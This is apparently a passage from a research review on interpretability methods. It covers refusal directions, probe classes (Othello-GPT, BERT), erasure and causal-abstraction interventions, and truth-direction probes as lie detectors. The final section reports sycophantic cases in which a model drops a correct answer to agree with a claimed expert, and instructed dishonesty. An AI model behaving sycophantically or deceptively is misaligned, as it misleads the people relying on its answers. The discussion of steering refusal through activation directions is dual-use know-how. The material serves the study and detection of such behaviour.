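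But a single refusal mechanism can't explain all the results. On a benchmark of harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes, Wollschläger and colleagues' optimized directions led models to refuse more of the harmful prompts at any given rate of unwanted refusals. If there were only one mechanism, every direction would give the same trade-off. Their independent directions also suggest more than one mechanism, and suppression experiments by Joad and colleagues suggest that different kinds of refusal share a component but don't depend on it alone. "One direction" is a reasonable description of what happens when researchers push a model toward refusal, but a poor description of what the model represents about the requests it refuses.

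### Could noise make one direction look like many?

Thirty-two prompts is a small sample for estimating a direction with thousands of coordinates. Two estimates of the same direction would differ by chance, so some of the apparent variety might be noise, and the expected size of this effect is easy to calculate.

Let *S*² be the squared length of the true difference between the two averages, and let *V* be the variance of activations within each class, added up over all coordinates. Their ratio is *k* = *V*/*S*², the noise relative to the signal. An average over *n* prompts has an error with variance *V*/*n*. Subtracting one average from another combines two such errors, so the squared length of the estimated direction is about *S*² + 2*V*/*n*. When two estimates come from separate prompts, their errors are unrelated, and in a space with many dimensions they mostly cancel out of the dot product.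 That leaves about *S*². The cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths:

expected cosine ≈ *S*² / (*S*² + 2*V*/*n*) = 1 / (1 + 2*k*/*n*)

If *k* is 16, the expected cosine is 0.5 with 32 prompts per class and 0.8 with 128. That much noise could produce a typical cosine like the one in Joad and colleagues' comparison even if every category had the same direction.

The formula changes when two estimates share their benign prompts, because the error in the benign average is then the same in both and makes them look more alike:

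expected cosine with shared benign prompts ≈ (1 + *k*/*n*) / (1 + 2*k*/*n*)

For *k* = 16, this gives 0.75 with 32 prompts and 0.9 with 128. The value never falls below 0.5, however large *k* is, as long as the two classes are equally variable. Most of the eleven categories drew on one pool of benign prompts, so the correct value for them lies between those given by the two formulas, depending on how many prompts they shared.

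The paper's checks show that *k* is much smaller than 16. Joad and colleagues repeatedly drew 32 prompts per class from the same category and compared the resulting directions, finding an average cosine between 0.96 and 0.99. In another test, directions from samples of 32 had an average cosine of 0.96 with a direction computed from thousands of prompts. These results imply a *k* of roughly 0.2 to 1.4.

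Some of the samples can't have been independent, because the pools for hate speech and professional advice each had only about 50 prompts, so any two samples of 32 from the same pool must share at least 14. But even if the benign prompts were identical too, the result for professional advice would imply a *k* of only about 2. Noise this small hardly affects the comparison between categories, and correcting for it would raise a cosine of 0.50 to about 0.52.

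Joad and colleagues also repeated the steering experiment in Gemma with up to 128 prompts per category, and no rate changed by more than 0.04. They take this as evidence that the directions are stable, but it is much weaker evidence than the resampling. Eleven quite different directions had already produced nearly the same rates at this strength, so a direction could change a lot without affecting the rates. Most categories also had fewer than 128 suitable prompts. The resampling is enough to settle whether the directions are stable, at least for Gemma at this layer and token.

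The number of prompts needed also depends on what a study tries to locate. In *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to find which layers of music generators control properties such as tempo, mood and instruments. In one model, Ace-Step, two of the 24 layers they tested stood out. They then repeated the analysis on 200 random subsets of the prompts and measured agreement with the result from the full set using the Jaccard index, the size of the overlap between two sets divided by the size of their union.

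| Prompt pairs per concept | Agreement on the top layer | Agreement on the top two | Agreement on the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| 34 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 115 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 230 (all) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every subset of 34 pairs picked out the same two layers, but only 65% ranked the same one first. So the claim that layers 7 and 8 control musical concepts is fairly safe only with about a dozen pairs or more, and the claim that layer 8 matters most isn't fully stable even with 115. The prompts in each pair differ only in the concept, such as "slow" and "fast", which removes much of the variation that unpaired prompts would add. The same kind of resampling can test whole circuits.

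### What the prompts contain

Adding more prompts from the same source reduces random error, but it can't correct for what those prompts have in common. Joad and colleagues computed many directions in the same way at the same layer and token, so their results allow a fairly direct comparison.

| What differs between the two directions | Cosine |
|---|---|
| A different sample of 32 prompts per class from the same category | 0.96 to 0.99 |
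| The same contrast (refused harmful minus accepted benign), but from another dataset | 0.70 on average |
| The category of request | −0.06 to 0.92, median 0.57 |
| Refused harmful minus accepted harmful, instead of minus accepted benign | 0.47 on average |
| Refused benign minus accepted benign, instead of refused harmful minus accepted benign | about 0.10 |

The direction hardly changes when different prompts are chosen from the same pool, but it changes a great deal when the pool or the contrast changes. In the second row, both directions compare refused harmful prompts with accepted benign ones, but one uses a dataset in which benign prompts, such as a question about how to "annihilate" bed bugs, resemble harmful ones. This removes some of the difference in wording between the two classes, and probably some of the direction too.

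The last row compares harmless prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it didn't, which should come closer to isolating refusal. The resulting direction is almost at right angles to the usual "refusal direction". Repeated estimates of it had an average cosine of 0.77 with each other, so noise isn't the main reason. Joad and colleagues conclude that the usual direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and benign prompts and is not a general refusal axis. This is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' finding that activations near the end of the prompt cluster by refusal, though the papers used different models for much of their analysis. Benign refusals are also rare, and they are hard to define because some are requests for clarification.

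People don't fully agree on what counts as a refusal either. When three of the paper's authors labeled responses to 450 prompts, any two agreed on 90–95% of the responses. Where they agreed, the classifier used for the steering results matched their label 96% of the time, and a simple search for phrases like "I'm sorry" matched it 90% of the time.

The choice of benign prompts also affects the cosine between refusal directions, and a larger sample wouldn't remove this effect. If the average activations for crime requests, incomplete requests and benign prompts form an equilateral triangle, the two refusal directions both start at the benign corner, so the angle between them is 60 degrees and their cosine is 0.5. This can happen even if the two categories are unrelated. A typical cosine of about 0.5 is therefore close to what three unrelated groups of prompts would give, and isn't strong evidence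 for or against a shared refusal mechanism. Some of the shared SAE features may likewise only mark how the benign prompts differ from everything else. Plain cosines also treat every axis of activation space alike, while a covariance-weighted cosine takes into account how much activations normally vary along each one.

Subject matter is another possible confound, because a direction for refusing crime requests might partly be a direction for crime. Joad and colleagues had a language model label the subject of every prompt and found that each category covered many subjects. They then rewrote the 32 prompts behind a direction to change the expected type of refusal while keeping the subject the same. If directions follow the type of refusal, steering with the new direction should change the reasons that the model gives. The change was clear in one of six tests. Steering with a direction from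 safety prompts rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals citing inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other tests showed the expected change in only 4 to 7 responses, and two didn't show it. These results make it unlikely that the directions are just about subject matter, but they only weakly support the paper's conclusion that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing.

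Prompt format can also change a direction, even when the behavior stays the same. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested seven types of prompt for computing steering vectors in Llama 2 7B, using 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. The prompt types produced vectors with clearly different directions, but the vectors worked about equally well on average and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Like refusal, then, other behaviors can have many directions with similar effects.

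Braun also found that steering is more reliable when the activation differences from individual examples point in similar directions. This similarity is closely related to having a small *k*. When *k* is large, collecting enough prompts will still give a precise average, but the average will describe many individual prompts poorly.

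## Linear, nonlinear and sparse probes

The difference-in-means directions from the refusal studies can also serve as probes. A researcher projects a new activation onto the direction and checks which side of a threshold it falls on. This is one of the simplest probes, and the most complex are small neural networks. The choice of probe affects what a study can find, because a weak probe can miss information that is in the layer, while a strong one can compute the answer itself from what the layer retains of the input.

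### What each kind of probe can detect

A linear probe multiplies the activation vector *h* by a learned matrix *W*, adds a learned vector *b*, and turns the results into a probability for each class:

linear probe: probabilities = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

With two classes this is logistic regression, and the boundary between the classes is flat. A probe with one hidden layer has an extra step in the middle:

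one-hidden-layer probe: probabilities = softmax(*W*₂ ReLU(*W*₁*h*))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets the probe draw bent boundaries and, with enough hidden units, approximate almost any function of the activation.

Difference in means and two-class logistic regression each give a single direction, but the two directions can differ. Suppose one neuron's value is a signal plus some noise, and a second neuron carries only the same noise. The second neuron has the same average in both classes, so difference in means ignores it. Logistic regression gives the second neuron a large weight because subtracting it from the first cancels the noise, even though the second neuron on its own carries no information about the property. A researcher who reads locations off the weights would report one neuron with difference in means and two with logistic regression.

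A *k*-sparse probe may use only *k* neurons or SAE features, so it tests whether a few units are enough to predict the class. Papers differ in how they pick the units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) ranks them by how much their average activation differs between positive and negative examples, while *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks them by mutual information, which measures how much information a feature's firing gives about the class. To choose a layer, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* fits a probe at every layer and keeps the one with the best score on the test set. This inflates the score slightly, and if several layers are nearly tied, chance decides which one counts as the location.

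Other probes, such as the attention probes in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), learn how much weight to give each token position, so their accuracy alone doesn't show which token carries the information.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known dispute about probe classes concerns Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained for *Emergent World Representations*. Its training data was 20 million random but legal games of the board game Othello, each written as a list of moves such as "A4". The model learned to predict legal next moves with no board in its input, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

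To find out whether the model tracks the board internally, the team trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly and probes with one hidden layer did well, so the team concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly. A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same model but labeled each square as "mine", "yours" or empty for the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes were almost perfect. The table gives error rates in percent.

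| After layer | Linear, black/white (Li) | One hidden layer, black/white (Li) | Linear, mine/yours (Nanda) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 4.6 | not given |

The last column may be one layer off. Nanda and colleagues also give an error of 9.1% before the first layer, where the vector encodes little more than the latest move. That can hardly be right, because they report elsewhere that a probe at that point can tell whether a square is empty only 76.8% of the time. The 9.1% probably belongs to layer 1, and every later figure one row further down. Either way, the linear mine/yours probe has a lower error than the nonlinear black/white probe at every layer where both have a figure. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple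 Transformers* (2023) independently reports similar results from a separately trained model.

The linear black/white probes barely outperformed a probe that detects which squares are occupied and guesses their colors at random. About 47% of squares are occupied on average, so such a probe would be wrong about 23.5% of the time.

Relabeling makes such a difference because black and white take turns being the player about to move. Suppose the model stores a number *r* for a square that is +1 if the disc there belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Suppose it also stores a number *t* that is +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is.

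| | Black to move (*t* = +1) | White to move (*t* = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Black disc | *r* = +1 | *r* = −1 |
| White disc | *r* = −1 | *r* = +1 |

A probe that distinguishes mine from yours only needs *r*. A linear probe for black would need a score *ar* + *ct* + *b* that is positive in both cells of the top row and negative in both cells of the bottom row. This is impossible because the two scores in each row add up to 2*b*, which would have to be both positive and negative. A probe with one hidden layer can separate the colors, because ReLU(*r* + *t*) + ReLU(−*r* − *t*) equals 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one. Difference in means also fails when the two players' turns are equally common, because the average of *r* is then zero for both colors. A *k*-sparse probe that ranks units by their average difference would therefore discard *r* before training.

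Both teams also showed that the model uses its representation of the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their nonlinear probe decoded a board with one disc flipped, then checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the changed board. Nanda and colleagues did the same by adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. Without an intervention, the predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors relative to the changed board. The nonlinear method reduced this to 0.12 and the linear one to 0.10. Nanda and colleagues say their results don't contradict the earlier ones, which seems right, because the black/white board is a nonlinear function of the activations and the mine/yours board is a linear one.

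They warn more broadly against "projecting our preconceptions", using the example of a neuron in an imagined model of physics that stores the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron could be described as a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. More data about the neuron wouldn't settle this, because both descriptions are correct. However, whether a linear probe finds a property depends on how the property is labeled. In Othello-GPT, the error of linear probes for black and white is nearly flat across layers, with its lowest point at layer 3, while the error of nonlinear probes is lowest at layer 7.

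The claim that models learn the board has since held up with other architectures and methods. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game and recovered board positions with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method.

### How much of the work the probe does

A strong probe raises the opposite worry, that its accuracy reflects what the probe learned, not what the model learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking this with a control task. They studied part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept it fixed, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only get them right by memorizing which word has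 which tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

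The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one, so we can learn little about ELMo from its high accuracy. The control also changes which layer seems to encode part of speech best, since layer 1 has higher accuracy but layer 2 has higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 may only seem better because word identity is easier to read from it, and most words are usually used as one part of speech.

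Layer 2's advantage comes entirely from its lower score on random tags. It also scored slightly lower on the real tags, so the result doesn't establish that layer 2 represents parts of speech better. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags also drops when the same probes read an untrained model, so this accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorization. Selectivity is therefore useful for spotting probes that may have too much capacity, but it is a poor basis for ranking layers.

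Recent comparisons suggest that the type of probe often matters less than it did in Othello, particularly in later layers. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studied models that keep track of a changing state, such as how deeply brackets are nested. At the layers where the paper locates this state, a small neural network beat a linear probe by at most 0.75 percentage points. The gap was about 6 points in the first layer of one model, which suggests that some information is encoded nonlinearly at first and becomes linear in later layers. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes were more accurate, but that accuracy followed the same pattern across layers for both kinds of probe. In one 28-layer model, it rose up to layer 20 and then fell.

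In early layers, a nonlinear probe's advantage may come from the input. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tested whether CLIP, a model that matches images with text, represents spatial relations in captions. A nonlinear probe raised the score for spatial relations at layer 2 to 0.214. But the same probe scored 0.218 on a list of the words in the caption, without using CLIP, so the improvement isn't evidence that CLIP had computed anything. A linear probe scored 0.359 on the same list, so a more flexible probe can also do worse.

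### Do BERT's layers follow a pipeline?

Before neural networks became standard, language software usually worked in stages. It tagged parts of speech, parsed the sentence, found names, worked out who did what to whom, and finally linked pronouns to the people or things they referred to. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) reported in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that the layers of BERT, a 2018 model trained to fill in missing words, follow roughly the same order.

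They measured this in two ways. In one, a probe read a weighted mix of all layers and learned the weights itself, and the researchers computed the average layer under those weights. In the other, they gave the probe one more layer at a time and recorded how much each addition improved the score:

expected layer = sum of (layer number × gain from that layer) / sum of all gains

Both measures gave the same order of tasks, but very different locations. In the 24-layer version of BERT, most gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow cues. So the expected layer depends partly on how many easy examples a dataset contains. It can also fall between the layers where the gains occur. For example, a task that gained 8 points at layer 2 and 2 points at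 layer 20 would have an expected layer of 5.6.

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) still reports an average of this kind, the average layer weighted by probe accuracy, among other measures. That figure tends to stay near the middle because even a layer with chance accuracy counts toward the average. In a 12-layer model, with layers numbered 0 to 11, and a two-way task, the weighted average is 4.6 if accuracy is 90% in the first six layers and 50% in the rest. If the two halves swap places, it is 6.4, less than two layers higher.

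Tenney and colleagues themselves found that the order holds only on average. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto", their probes first labeled Toronto as a place, and relabeled it as a team only in layers where they had also identified it as the thing being smoked. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, probed a Dutch and a multilingual model and found that the information for a single task was spread over several layers. In 2022, Niu, Lu and Penn argued that the evidence for a separation by layer was inconclusive. Their probe also accounted for token positions and random seeds, and they found stronger regularities than those tied to depth.

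All these studies measure where a probe can read linguistic information. The word "pipeline" also suggests that BERT uses the results of one stage to compute the next. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can't show how the model uses the information the probe finds.

### Why readable information may go unused

A layer can't contain more information about the input than the input itself does. Since the model computes each layer from the text, the following always holds:

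information about a property in any layer ≤ information about it in the text

If every text produces a different activation at each layer, as seems to be nearly true in practice, then no layer loses any information about the text. A probe with unlimited capacity and data would do equally well at every layer, and the information would have no particular location. Probes can locate information only in a form that a particular class of probe can read. The rest of the model may need it in another form, or not need it at all. Probe accuracy is therefore correlational evidence, and showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention.

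In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues erased properties from BERT's activations to see whether its behavior changed. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes did no better than always guessing the most common class. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions.

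The table shows the results for three properties in the last layer, when BERT could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing the most common class) | Word accuracy before | After erasing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
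| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could detect fairly well where phrases start, yet erasing this information from the last layer did no harm. Erasing it from the middle layers did some damage when BERT had to guess a hidden word, so the model may use phrase boundaries there and only carry them along afterwards. The method barely worked for another property, grammatical relations between words, because it removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random already cut word accuracy to 12.3%.

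Elazar and colleagues also applied the method to the pipeline dispute. When the words were visible, a probe could read parts of speech at every layer with more than 80% accuracy, but erasing this information lowered word accuracy most at layer 11 of 12, by 41 points. Tenney and colleagues had placed parts of speech earliest in the pipeline. When the words were hidden, erasing parts of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read them accurately only in layers near the top.

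The peak at layer 11 has another possible explanation. When information was erased at an early layer with the words visible, later layers rebuilt most of it, but they had little chance to do so after a late erasure. The effect at layer 3 could therefore be small because the model recovered the information, rather than because it didn't use the information there.

Erasure also removes only what a linear probe can find. Researchers who tried to erase black and white from Othello-GPT this way would have found little to remove and seen little change in its moves, and they might have concluded that the model ignores disc color. The opposite mistake is to remove one direction and assume that the information is gone. A new probe may find the same information elsewhere, so single-direction ablation is not a necessity test, as the full title of *Refit the Probe* states. The paper also describes an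 error at the last layer of one model, where the software returned activations from after a final rescaling step but the ablation changed them before it, so the probe and the intervention were working on different vectors.

### Interventions that are too flexible

Interventions don't fully avoid the problem of capacity either. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, a framework in which a network implements an algorithm if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. To test this, researchers learn a map that re-expresses an activation in new coordinates, and they assign some of those coordinates to a variable in the algorithm. They then use activation patching to replace only those coordinates with their values from a run on another input, and convert the result back into an ordinary activation. The score is the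 share of these swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any network that solves a task can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm for that task. Their main technical assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer can produce every output. The map can then act roughly as a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activation, writes the value of the algorithm's variable into the chosen coordinates, and, after a swap, converts the mixed coordinates into an activation that yields the required answer.

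They trained a small three-layer network to decide whether two pairs of items have the same relation, meaning that the items are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the scores for two of the three algorithms they tested dropped sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the relevant variables are in the earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, the drop disappeared. On a language task of working out which of two people is receiving something, nonlinear maps aligned an algorithm even with untrained models and models too small to do the task.

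The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that researchers can learn one that works on new data. Sutter and colleagues' maps generalized to new examples with familiar names, but scored low on names that hadn't appeared in training. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a practical defense.

Another defense is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable nonlinearly. This gives the restriction only limited support, because researchers who search mostly with linear maps are unlikely to find nonlinear variables.

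Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, describes how a linear map can combine two unrelated directions, one that only distinguishes the inputs and one that controls the output. Its main example is the false rule that a noun's gender determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has one coordinate for gender (−2 for "man", +2 for "woman") that no later computation uses, and another for number (−1 for singular, +1 for plural) that controls the verb. The activation for "man" is (−2, −1) and the one for "woman" is (+2, −1). A researcher takes the activation for "man" and replaces only its component along the diagonal (1, 1) with the one from "woman". This adds 2 to both coordinates, giving (0, +1), and the model writes "are" instead of "is". The intervention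 works every time, although gender doesn't affect verbs when the model runs normally.

They found such features in real models, for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related formal point that a network and an algorithm can agree under every matching intervention without this showing where the network represents each variable. A successful swap is therefore weaker evidence for a location when the researcher has trained the map to make swaps succeed. The swap would be more convincing if the model's own computation also connected the part that detects the property with the part that changes the output.

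## Truth and deception, and the choice of layer and training data

Linear probes are also the main tool in the search for a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which a language model separates true statements from false ones. Many researchers hope to use such a direction as a lie detector. Some papers report a truth direction that works across many topics, while others find that it fails on simple rewordings or that each task has its own direction. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in which layers researchers probed and which statements they used to train the probes. Studies of lying must also distinguish lies from other false statements.

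### Early probes and the case for a truth direction

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and concluded that the model's internal state reveals when it is lying. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this method and an unsupervised one by Burns and colleagues, which looks for a direction in the activations that separates statements from their opposites. According to their summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, both methods failed to generalize in very basic ways on LLaMA 30B. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers didn't generalize to statements containing the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that such methods are unlikely to succeed even if models do have beliefs, because a probe may detect something that merely accompanies truth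 in its training data, such as being commonly believed.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tried again with very simple statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and three Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used activation patching to decide where to probe. The model had to label the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false, and they copied in activations from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one layer and token position at a time. Three groups of activations pushed the answer toward "TRUE", one at the city's name, one at the end of the statement, and one at the end of the prompt. The first group probably encodes the city and the last encodes the answer, so they probed the group at the end of the statement. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this meant layer 15 at the full stop.

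True and false statements separated along a line there, and in the two larger models a probe trained on one topic usually worked on others. Probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark also checked that the probes weren't just detecting likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, so likely negated statements tend to be false. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance at classifying negated statements as true or false.

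They then added each probe's direction to the activations to see whether the model would treat false statements as true. With training data that included both statements and their negations, the difference-in-means direction closed 85% of the gap between the 13-billion-parameter model's answers to false and true statements. The logistic regression direction closed only 33%, though the two probes classified statements about equally well. But the difference-in-means direction for likely text closed 70% of the gap, despite being a poor guide to truth. The steering test used statements about Spanish words, for which truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95. The transfer between topics is therefore better evidence of a truth direction than the steering.

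### Negation and the choice of layer

In 2024, Bürger and colleagues explained the failures on negated statements by proposing two directions instead of one. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, write their model in roughly this form:

activation ≈ average for the topic + *τg* + *τpq*

Here *τ* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector *g* is a general truth direction, and *q* is a direction whose meaning depends on whether the statement is negated.

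The formula shows when a probe will fail. Among affirmative statements, the average true activation minus the average false one is 2(*g* + *q*). Among negated statements it is 2(*g* − *q*). A difference-in-means probe trained on affirmative statements therefore separates negated ones by an amount proportional to

(*g* + *q*) · (*g* − *q*) = |*g*|² − |*q*|²

If *g* is longer than *q*, the probe also works on negated statements. If *g* and *q* are equally long, it does no better than chance on those statements, and if *q* is longer, it swaps true and false.

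Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found all three cases in a single model. They trained linear probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their main results are for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order.

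From layer 4 onward, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities classified new statements of the same kind almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10 they scored close to 0 on the negated versions, and they began to classify these well only in the middle layers. The lengths of the two directions, *q* and *g*, changed accordingly. At layer 7, *q* explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and *g* about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 *g* explained more than *q*.

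Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional account describes a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. The account is still correct for layer 12, and the formula fits the other layers as well. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in Llama 2 13B, where statements about cities and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, then at right angles, and finally in the same direction.

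The early probes may mainly capture the "close association" between city and country that Marks and Tegmark suggested. Paris and France go together in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first statement is true. The product *τp* in the formula is +1 exactly when the city and country belong together, so early layers may represent this match before the model has taken "not" into account. Poulis and colleagues say that the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, meaning whether a statement contains "not". That can't be quite right, because polarity couldn't help the probe when all the training statements were affirmative. A feature with the same value for every negated statement would also give an AUROC of 0.5 rather than 0.

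These results largely settle the dispute over negation for simple factual statements. A probe trained without negated statements can succeed or fail on negated ones in the same model, depending on the layer.

### Harder statements and explicit instructions

Poulis and colleagues also tested, on nine tasks, whether a truth direction for simple facts extends to statements that take several steps to check.

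| Task | What has to be checked | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1 | One negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | A count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | A count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
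| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece, followed by six cities |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

Probes for F0 to F3 were almost perfect by the early to middle layers, while those for F4, F5 and the arithmetic tasks peaked much later. A researcher who picked a layer using simple facts could therefore conclude that the model doesn't represent whether arithmetic statements are true at all. F3 behaves like the simple tasks probably because a model can check each city separately without counting. When the list grew from two cities to three, AUROC fell from almost 1 to about 0.8, and longer lists changed it little.

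A probe can fail on another task even when the activations contain the relevant information. At layer 25, a probe trained on F3 scored only 0.57 on F4, but one trained on F4 itself scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about whether the count was right, but the F3 direction didn't capture it. The failures on the hardest arithmetic are harder to interpret. Poulis and colleagues labeled each equation by whether it was correct and didn't analyze the models' own answers, so a probe may fail because the model couldn't work out the result. The harder statements also tend to be longer, and the study couldn't rule out length as a cause.

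Asking the model to judge a statement changed the directions too. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For F0 to F2, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones, and the old probes for F0 and F1 did much worse on the new activations at certain layers. But some transfer between tasks improved. At layer 25, the A1 probe's average score on F0 to F2 rose from 0.96 to 1.00 with the instructions.

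A control experiment suggests why the directions changed. When the prompt included the question but not "Answer:", the directions stayed close to the originals. After "Answer:", the model is about to reply, so the probe may be detecting the upcoming "yes" or "no". If so, the original and changed directions partly represent different properties, which would explain why they differ. Similarly, the supposed representation of arithmetic truth in *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* turned out to encode the model's own prediction.

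### The truthfulness spectrum hypothesis

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that truth directions that work for every kind of truth coexist with others that work for several kinds or only one. A probe trained on one kind of statement may find a mixture of these directions, so its failure on other kinds doesn't show that a general direction is missing.

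They tested this mainly in Llama 3.3 70B, using five types of truth:

- Definitional: "A triangle has three sides."
- Empirical: "Water boils at 100°C at sea level."
- Logical: "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C."
- Fictional: "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor."
- Ethical: judgments about whether a described action is wrong.

Ying and colleagues chose layer 33 because probes transferred best between these types there, so this choice already favored finding general directions. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In the sycophantic cases, the model first answered a science question, then changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the "expectation-inverted" cases, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements counted as lies because they went against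 that request.

A probe that responds only to factual truth should score close to 0 on the expectation-inverted data, since the labels are reversed. That low score is a failure only if the probe was supposed to track honesty in context. Failure on sycophantic lies is more informative, because the model abandons an answer it would otherwise have given.

A single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that general truth directions exist, and it is proof under their definition, which depends only on what a probe can read from a direction. But the joint probe might be adding up several specific signals. If one coordinate tracked factual falsehoods and another tracked sycophantic lies, their sum could detect both, even if the model had no common representation of the two. The joint probe also had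 to classify true statements as honest in most of the data and as dishonest in the expectation-inverted data, so "truth" is a doubtful name for what it found.

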